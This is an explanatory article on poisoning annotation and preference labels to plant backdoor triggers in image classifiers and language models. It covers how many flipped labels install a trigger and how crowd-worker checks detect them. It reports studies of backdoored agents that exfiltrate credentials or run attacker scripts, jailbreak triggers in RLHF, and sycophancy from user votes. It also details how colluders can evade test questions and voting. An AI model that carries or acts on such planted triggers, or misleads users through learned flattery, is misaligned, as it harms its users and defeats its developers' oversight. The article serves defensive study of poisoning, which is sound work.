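# Poisoned annotation and preference labels: how many it takes to plant a trigger, and how they are detected

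## Planted triggers, corrupted labels and the two thresholds

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training examples. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, so that the trained model behaves normally until the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. The people who label training data are well placed to do this because developers hire them to decide the right answers. They may be crowd workers sorting photographs, clinicians reading scans, or annotators comparing a chatbot's answers.

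Suppose a worker labels thousands of photographs of trucks and deer correctly, but labels every truck with a small yellow sticker on its door as a deer. A model trained on these labels learns to tell trucks from deer. It also learns the sticker rule, because the rule has no exceptions in the training data. Anyone can then make the model misclassify a truck by putting such a sticker on its door. The sticker is the trigger, and each deliberately wrong label is a label flip.

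Real triggers can be much harder to see than a sticker. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack in which the trigger was the length of the input, so no single word looked odd. The trigger need not even be in the training data, in which case searching the data for it finds nothing. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tests one such attack, called FLIP, which changes labels but leaves the images unaltered. The test flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model trained on them classified 99.7% of test trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern was laid over the picture.

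The poisoning rate is the share of examples in a named dataset that are corrupted, so those 1,500 flips make a rate of 3%. The rate depends on which dataset is named. Truck images received 1,297 of the flips, so about a quarter of them had a wrong label, while 97% of labels in the whole dataset were unchanged.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses a trigger

Many labels are wrong without anyone intending harm. Preference data is noisy because the judgements are hard, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). Careless errors mostly come from blurred pictures, tiredness or vague instructions. They rarely line up with one feature that somebody can reproduce later, so they make a model somewhat worse without giving anyone control over it. They do make an attack harder to notice, though. Jha, Hayase and Oh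 (2023) argue in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that colluding workers can mislabel a dataset unnoticed because everyone already expects crowd labels to be uneven. For example, a project that expects one wrong label in twenty has no obvious reason to worry when it finds one in thirty.

A saboteur instead wants the model to perform badly overall, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning. Flipping labels at random is the simplest way to attempt this, but it may require corrupting a large share of the data, and a developer who monitors standard performance measures such as accuracy will usually notice the damage.

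Watching accuracy does not help against a trigger, because the developer measures accuracy on the wrong inputs. Two quantities are involved:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

An ordinary test set contains few or no triggered inputs, so the attack success rate can be anywhere from zero to 100% while clean accuracy stays the same. In Dey and Islam's experiment, clean accuracy fell from 92.57% with honest labels to 89.47% with poisoned ones. Only someone who could compare the two models would see that drop, and a real project has just one. Jha and his co-authors got nearly the same result with a smaller drop. When they flipped 2% of the labels, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points and attack success reached 99.4%. With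 preference labels, there may be no drop at all. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, and the models they trained to score responses kept their accuracy on clean test examples. Normal clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model is free of triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models, which behave normally under almost all conditions even when backdoored.

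The attack success rate is above zero even without poisoning, because models make mistakes. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer, so a 6% success rate would be good evidence of a planted trigger for the trucks but not for the dogs. For language models, the rate also depends on what counts as success. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, counted the written responses that complied with a harmful request. Other researchers check only whether the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's response than to the honest one, which is easier to achieve. The two measures can give different results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with 10% poisoned preference pairs learned the planted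 preference but only partly reflected it in the text they wrote.

### The installation threshold and the detection threshold

Two thresholds matter to anyone running an annotation project. The installation threshold is the smallest number or share of corrupted labels at which the trigger works in the trained model, and the detection threshold is the smallest number or share at which a given check raises an alarm.

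Suppose a trigger needs 300 flipped labels, and the project's check flags a problem only once 500 labels are wrong. An attacker who flips 400 gets a working trigger and passes the check. If the check flagged a problem at 200 instead, the attacker couldn't install the trigger without being detected. Quality control fails when the installation threshold (here 300) is below the detection threshold (here 500), which depends on the task and the check.

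Dey and Islam showed how much this can vary within a single dataset. Their check flags an image's label if more than half of the most similar images have a different one. For each pair of classes, they counted how many images an attacker could relabel without being flagged. The count was zero for trucks relabelled as deer and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. When they restricted the attacker to flips that would pass the check, attack success on the trucks fell from 99.9% to 0.2%, because there was nothing left to flip. On the dogs, it declined gradually as they tightened the limit. They also tested two other pairs, with 72 and 82 passable flips. After a related audit removed suspicious labels, attack success was still about 24% on all three pairs with passable flips. The count therefore separated pairs with no passable flips from pairs with some, but it did not rank the latter by attack success,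 and only one pair tested had none.

The installation threshold depends on the model, the training run, the trigger and the attack success rate required to say that the trigger works. Experiments mostly give an upper bound on it. If an attack succeeds with 1,500 flips, then 1,500 are enough, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. The detection threshold depends on how many false alarms the project will tolerate, since a check that flags half the dataset will catch almost anything. It also depends on what the attacker knows, because an attacker who has seen the check can choose flips that pass it.

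NIST notes that searches for poisoned training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, so an attacker who poisons more data to strengthen a trigger is generally easier to detect. But NIST also cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if most of the trucks in a dataset really did have stickers, a model would learn to associate stickers with trucks, just as it would if an attacker had planted the pattern. A detection threshold therefore applies only to a specific check and its assumptions, and a claim that a dataset has "passed quality control" means little unless the reader knows which check it passed.

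### What each kind of annotator controls

Jha and his co-authors showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing labels alone. The developer supplies the images, and a crowd worker usually controls only the labels. For years this looked like a safeguard, because the standard backdoor required the attacker to alter both the image and its label.

A clinician who labels data controls the label and sometimes the input as well. A radiologist who grades scans for a dataset decides the grade, but the image comes from the scanner. A physician whose own notes become the training text has more control, because they write both the input and the diagnosis attached to it. They could place a trigger phrase in the notes without touching any other part of the data pipeline. The source of a clinical project's inputs determines which kind of attacker it faces, so that source is worth establishing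 before choosing any checks.

A preference annotator often controls the prompt as well as the ranking. In the public Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two responses. That person can put a trigger word in the prompt and then choose the wrong response, which is how Rando and Tramèr simulated their attacker. The annotator can't edit the responses, because a language model writes them. Rando and Tramèr note that a project could have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses, so that neither would control both the trigger and the label.

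Ordinary users of a chatbot can also act as annotators when the provider trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They control only their prompts and votes, but Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that this is enough to change what a model tells other people, because an attacker can use a prompt to steer the model towards a particular response and then vote for it.

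### From preference pairs to a tuned model

A classifier learns directly from its labels, whereas preference labels shape a model less directly, which affects how many labels an attacker needs to flip.

Developers start with a language model they have already trained on example conversations. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks one as better. The prompt x, the chosen response A and the rejected response B form a preference pair. A label flip in preference data swaps A and B.

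To turn many such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of two points gives about 88%.

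The reward model is a second model that learns to produce these scores. Its training objective is to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible:

minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) over all preference pairs

If the reward model already scores the better response two points higher, an honest label barely changes the score difference, while a swapped label pushes it in the wrong direction about seven times as strongly. On ordinary prompts, the many honest pairs outweigh the swapped ones. But if every pair with the trigger is swapped, no honest pairs offset them on those prompts, and the reward model can fit both groups by scoring responses one way when the trigger is absent and the opposite way when it is present.

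From here there are two common ways to tune the language model itself. PPO is a reinforcement learning method. The language model, written π, produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts π towards responses that score well:

maximise the average reward r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from the starting model π₀)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted, and β sets how heavily drift counts against the reward. Annotators take no part in this stage, so a poisoned label must first corrupt the reward model. The language model must then produce the harmful kind of response often enough when the trigger is in the prompt for the corrupted scores to reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr, who used the word "SUDO" as their trigger, found that the reward model was easy to poison but that the attack was surprisingly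 hard to transfer to the language model.

DPO skips the reward model and tunes the language model on the pairs themselves:

maximise the average of log σ(β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each response's score replaced by a measure of how much likelier the tuned model makes that response than the starting model did. A swapped pair therefore directly trains the language model to make the worse response likelier relative to the better one, with no intermediate step where the effect could be lost. This should make DPO the easier target, and Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work that found it was.

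### How poisoned labels reach a developer

Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often buy or download instruction and preference data from third parties whose integrity they cannot fully verify. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets as a supply-chain risk for coding agents. Help Net Security reports that the length-triggered attack needs as few as 90 poisoned examples, which could arrive in a contractor's delivery or a crowdsourced collection without setting off any volume-based alarm. The remaining route is user feedback, which anyone with an account can submit if the provider trains on votes.

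Poisoning has happened outside research. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. It also lists campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples that led the VirusTotal service to misclassify a malware family. None of these involved preference labels, but in each case the system kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it, as does a chatbot retrained on user votes. Hilel and colleagues point to a related episode at OpenAI, where training on user feedback unexpectedly produced an unacceptably sycophantic model. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that votes from ordinary users can change a deployed model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

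## How many corrupted labels it takes, and whether to count them or take their share

Anyone designing checks for a planted trigger has to decide how many corrupted labels those checks must be able to detect. Published results vary widely. Researchers have planted a working trigger with as few as two corrupted examples, while in another setting about 50,000 had almost no effect.

The effect of dataset size on an attack depends on whether the trigger needs a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number. Suppose a dataset grows from 50,000 labels to 1,000,000. If the trigger needs a fixed share, the attacker has to corrupt twenty times as many labels. If it needs a fixed number, the attacker's work stays the same, and a reviewer has to search twenty times as many labels to find the corrupted ones.

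### What flipped labels alone can do

For crowdsourced image labels, the most detailed figures come from the label-only attack FLIP. Jha and colleagues' attacker has a trigger and a target class, and can see the training images. The attacker privately trains models with a conventional backdoor, altering both images and labels, and records how the models change during training. An optimisation then searches for labels on the unaltered images that would make a new model change in a similar way. It scores every image, and the attacker flips the labels with the highest scores. The same attack was therefore easy to test with different numbers of flipped labels.

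Much of the attack's strength comes from the choice of images. When Jha and his co-authors instead relabelled random trucks as deer, or chose the images that most resembled the trigger pattern, they needed roughly ten times as many label flips, and clean accuracy fell quickly.

The table gives their attack success rates, averaged over ten runs. ResNet-32, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are image-classification networks. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are photograph collections with 100 and 200 classes.

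| Dataset and network | Trigger | 150 flips | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | patches in four corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | faint wave pattern | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | faint wave pattern | 13.1% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
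| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | faint wave pattern | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | faint wave pattern | 8.2% | 24.7% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | faint wave pattern | 10.6% | 31.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

With 300 flips, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10, success on the same network was 95%, 55% or 6% depending only on the trigger. Changing the network mattered almost as much. With the wave pattern, 500 flips gave 87% success on ResNet-32 and 21% on VGG-19. If a trigger counts as working at 90% success, the threshold for the corner patches is between 150 and 300 flips. For the three altered pixels, it is above 1,500, if it exists at all. On Tiny-ImageNet, tripling the number of flips from 500 to 1,500 raised success by only one percentage point.

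These figures assume an attacker who knows a good deal about the project, though not necessarily the exact network. With 1,500 flips, those designed for ResNet-32 reached 98% success on ResNet-18, unexpectedly better than flips designed for ResNet-18 itself. The attack was more sensitive to how many of the training images the attacker had seen. It was less effective when the developer retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network, where 1,500 flips gave 40% success. A lone crowd worker is also limited by the platform, which decides which images they label. A worker who receives a random tenth of the dataset can make only about a tenth of the flips that FLIP would select, so the larger counts in the table describe a group of colluding workers better than an individual.

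Dey and Islam reproduced the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 flipped labels and got a 99.7% success rate, averaged over three training runs, close to the published 99.8%. They also attacked three other pairs of classes and got success rates between 94% and 99% before applying any of the defences described in "Auditing a finished label set before training".

With their second trigger, Dey and Islam got 32.4% success where Jha and his co-authors had published 99.9%, although clean accuracy matched to within a few hundredths of a point. This is a poor test of whether the original result holds up, because Dey and Islam ran it only once and put a patch in one corner of the image, while the published figure was for patches in all four. The result fits the pattern in the table, where a less conspicuous trigger needs more flips, but the three-pixel results are better evidence because they come from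 a like-for-like comparison.

### The case for counting

FLIP's figures can't be used to tell whether the count or the share of corrupted labels matters, because the main comparison varies the number of flips without changing the size of each dataset. Separating the two requires adding clean data while keeping the number of corrupted examples fixed. The researchers who have done this worked with language models, and their attackers wrote whole training examples instead of only changing labels, so the results apply to label flips only by analogy.

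The largest test is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They first studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each body of text. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase immediately followed by random gibberish.

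Models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a piece of text is. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and 250 documents produced rises above 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well at about a twentieth of the share, so planting this behaviour took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every model size.

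An annotation project is more like their fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning comes later, when a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Souly and her co-authors fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, a few of which contained a trigger and an answer in German. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. They found the same with Llama 3.1 8B and a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests.

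They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the number of examples in the dataset and k the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Solving for the k that gives a success rate A puts the dataset size inside two logarithms:

k ≈ ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/A) ] / ln(1/0.9)

A logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly, so for 80% success, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises k by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that quite different formulas could fit the same points, and the 0.9 is rounded. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little dataset size matters than for predicting a count.

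Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, asked the same question about a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands, so that once the system date reached 2026 it would add a command sending the user's credentials to an attacker. Their attacker is the model's publisher rather than an annotator, but they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, which is necessary to answer the question. They made 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the trigger as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

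No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the trigger, even where poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. When the team grouped the runs by share instead, the pattern was less regular:

| Poisoned share of the training data | Runs that installed the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
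| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The success rate climbs from 0% to 100% with one dip in the middle, so Pallakonda and his co-authors' conclusion that there is no steady trend seems too strong. But most runs with a larger share of corrupted labels also had a larger count, so the table would look similar even if only the count mattered. The failures below 750 are more convincing evidence for the count, because the share was high in those runs and the count was low. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5 experiments.

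Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differed only in their random starting conditions, yet the attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The training loss, the error measure developers watch during training, was almost identical in all four, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had a working trigger.

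The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the trigger stayed hidden. Among runs that installed it, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The others had learned the harmful command without learning to wait for the date, and ordinary testing would probably expose them. Adding clean data to a heavily poisoned dataset can therefore help the attacker.

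### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

It seems natural that a million honest labels should drown out 250 bad ones. A rough calculation shows why they may not. Take a dataset of n examples, k of them corrupted, and a developer who makes E passes through it with learning rate η, which sets the size of each update to the model. If every update averages over the whole dataset, the corrupted examples supply k/n of each update, and there is one update per pass:

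total pull of the corrupted examples ≈ η × E × k/n

This depends on the share. But developers normally update the model after each small batch of m examples. Every corrupted example then comes up once per pass and supplies 1/m of the update for its batch, however large the dataset is:

total pull of the corrupted examples ≈ η × E × k/m

If the developer fixes the number of passes over the data, how often the model trains on corrupted labels depends on how many there are, not on the size of the dataset. If the developer fixes the number of updates instead, size matters too, because a larger dataset gets fewer passes.

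In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in LLaMA-3-8B using fewer than ten poisoned examples, then doubled the clean data without changing the poisoned examples. Attack success fell to 0% when each update averaged over the whole dataset, but reached up to 71% in individual runs when they trained on the same data in small batches. A team that tested its data with whole-dataset updates and then trained its product in small batches would wrongly conclude that the product was safe from the attack.

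The calculation wrongly treats training as simple addition. It implies that a learning rate sixteen times higher should cut the required count to a sixteenth. In experiments by Souly and her co-authors, such an increase cut it only from 90 examples to 20, rather than to about 6.

It also leaves out the effect of the clean examples, which depends on what they contain. Most clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no reason to unlearn the planted rule, though data that resembles the poisoned examples more closely might. In the Llama experiment, the team paired every poisoned request with a harmful request that had no trigger and was answered with a refusal. The hundredfold increase was in ordinary, harmless instructions, so the experiment didn't test a hundredfold increase in refusals.

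The same doubt applies more strongly to FLIP, because its trigger never appears in the training images and the honestly labelled trucks contradict the flipped ones. Adding 100,000 honestly labelled trucks might therefore weaken the attack, even though adding 100,000 English answers did not weaken the German one. For label flips, it is sensible to assume that the count matters, though this hasn't been established. If that assumption is wrong, the result is some extra checking, which is better than missing a working trigger by wrongly relying on the share.

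### Why there is no universal count

Even if the count matters more than the share, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give good reason not to take 250 as the number that a project must be able to notice. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text that included some poisoned documents, then put each model through three further stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

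One experiment tested three poisoning rates on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. The model had 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt contained the harmful command, which is a generous measure.

| Share of the pretraining text | Approximate number of documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
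|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

About 50,000 documents, two hundred times as many as in the gibberish experiment, had almost no effect on the finished agent. Each row is a single run, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. The trigger did have an effect at the lowest rate, since the model never produced the command on the same tasks without it. A 1.4% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

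The results show that a count from one experiment can be far too low for another. They don't show that the share matters, because the amount of text was the same throughout. Two differences probably account for most of the gap. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than issuing a particular command in the right format. Also, Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish trigger straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues measured theirs after all the later training.

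Later training can weaken triggers considerably. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, training on a further 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the German trigger's success rate to below 30%. Those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write them. Unrelated data can also work, but much more is needed. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero.

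The choice of trigger changed the result as much as it did for FLIP. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts and an ordinary-looking folder name on 92.7%, averaged over three runs. With the folder name as the trigger, success ranged from 3.2% to 92.7% depending on how the poisoned documents were written. The folder name also worked more often in a larger model, on 52% of prompts with 1.7 billion parameters compared with 13% with 0.6 billion. Model size had made no difference in the gibberish experiment, so whether larger models are easier to poison or just as easy depends on the behaviour being planted.

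An attack's success can depend heavily on which poisoned examples are used, even when the behaviour, trigger, model, clean data and number of poisoned examples are fixed. Under these conditions, Muhamed and colleagues found success rates from 3% to 80%. In one test, they used nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones to make the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger was present. Random sets of nine averaged 20% success, and the strongest set the team found reached 80%. With Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model, one pair of poisoned examples among 200 clean ones reached 72%, while random pairs averaged 16%.

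At this scale, one more example can raise the success rate sharply. In one series, it went from 0% with two examples to 33% with three and 76% with four. Researchers who tried only random sets, or stopped at two examples, would have concluded that such small numbers were harmless.

Most researchers drew their poisoned examples at random or generated them without comparing sets, so a number that failed for them may still be enough for a more careful attacker. A project therefore can't assume that fewer than 750 poisoned examples are safe, even though the credential-stealing trigger never installed below that number. For the same reason, a project that measures its own threshold by corrupting random labels in a test copy of its data will tend to set it too high.

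The installation threshold therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and how the model is trained. Someone setting a detection target should start from the experiment most like their own project, then go lower in case an attacker chooses examples better. For a crowdsourced image dataset like CIFAR-10, that means being able to detect fewer than 300 flips, and preferably fewer than 150, since 150 still gave 28% success with the corner patches. For a few hundred fine-tuning examples, it can mean detecting two. Preference pairs have different thresholds, which are covered in "How many corrupted preference labels it takes to change a language model".

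### The same 250 labels in three datasets

Suppose a project team decides that 250 corrupted labels would be enough to plant a trigger, and its quality check raises an alarm when 1% of the labels in the dataset are corrupted. For simplicity, assume that the check flags every corrupted label and no honest ones, which no real check does.

| Size of dataset | 250 labels as a share | Corrupted labels needed for a 1% alarm | Does the check raise an alarm? |
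|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 50 | Yes |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 500 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | No |

The check works well on the smallest dataset, where the alarm goes off at a fifth of the number of corrupted labels the attacker needs. In the dataset of 50,000 labels, the attacker could corrupt almost twice as many as necessary and still pass. In the dataset of 1,000,000, they could corrupt 9,999, about forty times as many as necessary. To catch 250 corrupted labels in the largest dataset, the project would have to lower the alarm threshold from 1% to 0.025%.

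Real projects rarely inspect every label, which makes corrupted labels in the large datasets even harder to find. A reviewer who rechecks 1,000 random labels will find, on average, 50 corrupted ones in the smallest dataset, five in the middle one and 0.25 in the largest. The sample from the largest dataset, which has a million labels, has a 78% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to recheck about 60, 600 or 12,000 labels, respectively.

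A reviewer who finds a corrupted label may also fail to recognise it as part of an attack, because honest annotators make mistakes too. If 5% of honest labels are wrong, the million labels already contain about 50,000 mistakes, and the attacker's 250 raise the error rate to roughly 5.02%. No reviewer would notice that change from the overall rate. In the dataset of 5,000, the same 250 nearly double the number of errors.

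A growing project should therefore set its target as a count and recalculate the corresponding percentage whenever the dataset changes size. This applies to small datasets too. The nine poisoned examples that reached 80% success were among 900 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.99%, so a check set to flag rates of 1% or more would have missed them.

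## Checking crowd annotators: test questions, repeated labels and agreement

Crowdsourcing projects usually screen annotators before they start, mix test questions into their work, collect several labels for each item, and score each worker by how often they agree with the others. Projects adopted these controls mainly to deal with careless or unqualified workers, but a saboteur may be qualified and may label 97% of the items as carefully as anyone else.

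### Entry qualifications

Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let a project limit its tasks to workers from certain countries, or to those with a long record and a high approval rate (the share of their past work that other projects accepted). In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) tried several such limits while having eight workers label each Reddit comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. They measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority label, excluding comments on which fewer than five workers agreed.

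Limiting who could take part helped a little. Accepting only workers from four English-speaking countries raised agreement from 0.716 to 0.742. Requiring a 98% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks, instead of 96% and 100, raised it from 0.716 to 0.748, but a batch then took four days instead of less than one. Accepting only British workers gave 0.842, but too few took part to finish the batches. The team also tried an entry test of ten sample comments with a pass mark of 80%. Only 11 of the 47 people who took it passed, and workers completed only 20 of the 1,600 tasks, so the team dropped the test.

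Several prolific workers who labelled comments without reading them still got past the stricter limits. Rizoiu and colleagues explain that many projects hesitate to reject bad work because workers can retaliate with bad reviews, so a careless worker can keep a high approval rate. Finding such workers late is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

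A record of good work is even weaker evidence that a worker isn't a saboteur, because a saboteur can do good work until the project lets them in. At the rates in the Reddit study, 1,000 tasks would take about twelve and a half hours and earn the worker $100. The requirement is more useful against someone who needs many accounts, because each account needs its own record, and building records for twenty accounts would take about 250 hours.

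### Hidden test questions

A test question, or gold question, is an item whose answer the project already knows. The project hides it among the ordinary work and checks whether the annotator gets it right. If someone flips a share f of their labels at random and otherwise makes no mistakes, their chance of passing g test questions is:

chance of no misses = (1 − f)^g

For a worker who flips 5% of labels, 0.95^59 is about 0.05, so it takes 59 test questions to have a 95% chance of catching even one flip. Lower rates take many more:

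| Share of labels flipped at random | Test questions for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.6% | 498 |

These numbers are per worker. Checking 100 workers at the 5% level would take 5,900 answers to test questions, although different workers can answer the same questions.

Honest workers miss test questions too. Suppose they get 5% of items wrong and the saboteur gets 10% wrong in total. A project that dismissed people after one miss would lose nearly all its honest workers within 59 questions. To catch 95% of such saboteurs while wrongly accusing only 5% of honest workers, the project would need to ask each person about 290 questions and fail anyone who missed more than 20.

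All of this assumes that the flips are as likely to fall on test questions as on other items. A saboteur who flips labels only on items with the trigger, like the worker who mislabels only trucks with stickers, passes every test question that doesn't contain the trigger. If one test question in a hundred shows a truck with a sticker, the worker has to answer 299 test questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

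The project can't add the trigger to its test questions because it doesn't know what the trigger is, but it can draw the questions at random from the real data. If staff instead pick clear, typical examples, the correct labels are easier to settle, but the questions may leave out the unusual features that an attacker would use. Random test questions also offer some protection against a label-only attack such as FLIP, because they may include some of the images that the attacker has to mislabel.

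Colluding workers can also compare notes, which makes it easier to recognise a test question that the project gives to many people. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) warn that test questions may fail where participants collude. They also note that some tasks have several equally good answers, which matters for preference work and is discussed again in "What annotator checks can see in preference data".

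### Several labels per item and a vote

Collecting several labels for each item and keeping the majority label prevents a worker from deciding an item's label alone. How much this helps depends on how many workers are colluding.

Suppose a share a of the workers collude, the project assigns workers to items at random, and honest workers are always right. With one label per item, the colluders decide a share a of the items. With three labels, they need at least two of the three places. The chance of exactly two is 3a²(1 − a) and the chance of all three is a³, which add up to 3a² − 2a³. The table gives the share of colluders needed to decide 0.6% and 3% of the items, which match 300 and 1,500 flips in CIFAR-10:

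| Labels per item | Share of items the colluders decide | Colluders needed to decide 0.6% | Colluders needed to decide 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.6% | 3% |
| 3 | 3a² − 2a³ | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 10a³ − 15a⁴ + 6a⁵ | 8.8% | 15.7% |

Collecting three labels per item instead of one triples the cost of labelling and more than triples the number of colluders needed to decide the labels of 3% of the items. The benefit is larger when the colluding group is small. If 3% of the workers collude on a dataset of 50,000 items, they decide 1,500 items when each item gets one label, about 130 when each gets three and about 13 when each gets five.

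The vote protects even better than this against a trigger, because the colluders can't choose which items end up mislabeled. If they make up 10.4% of the workers, they outvote the honest workers on about 3% of the trucks with stickers, and the other 97% keep their correct label. A rule with that many exceptions is hard for a model to learn. The vote also weakens an attack like FLIP, which depends on flipping the labels of particular images.

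In practice, honest workers also make mistakes, which makes collusion more effective. If honest workers mislabel 10% of items in a two-class task, a majority vote of three mislabels 2.8% of items even without colluders. If 3% of the workers collude and always give the wrong label, the error rate rises to 4.4%. In 50,000 items, that adds about 800 wrong labels, compared with 130 if honest workers made no mistakes. Most of the extra errors come from items with one colluder where one of the two honest workers also chose the wrong label.

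Random assignment matters even more. On many platforms workers pick their own tasks, and a few people can do much of the work. Two colluders who arrange to label the same item win a three-worker vote on it every time, however many honest workers the project has. A project that relies on voting should therefore assign the items itself and limit how many each person can label. It should also keep each vote with the worker's identity, because the checks below are all based on who voted against the majority label.

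### Scoring workers by agreement

Researchers can also use the votes to assess the annotators. After the test batches, Rizoiu and colleagues expected agreement of about 0.80, but agreement in their first two full batches of 1,000 comments was 0.746 and 0.710. They looked through the labels and found that the prolific workers mentioned earlier were answering at random or following a fixed pattern to save time.

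To find the rest, the team scored each worker by the share of their labels that matched the majority of the other seven workers. They removed everyone below 0.25 and had the affected comments labelled again. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in the first batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the second. For later batches, they admitted only people who had already labelled at least 20 comments with a score of 0.5 or more.

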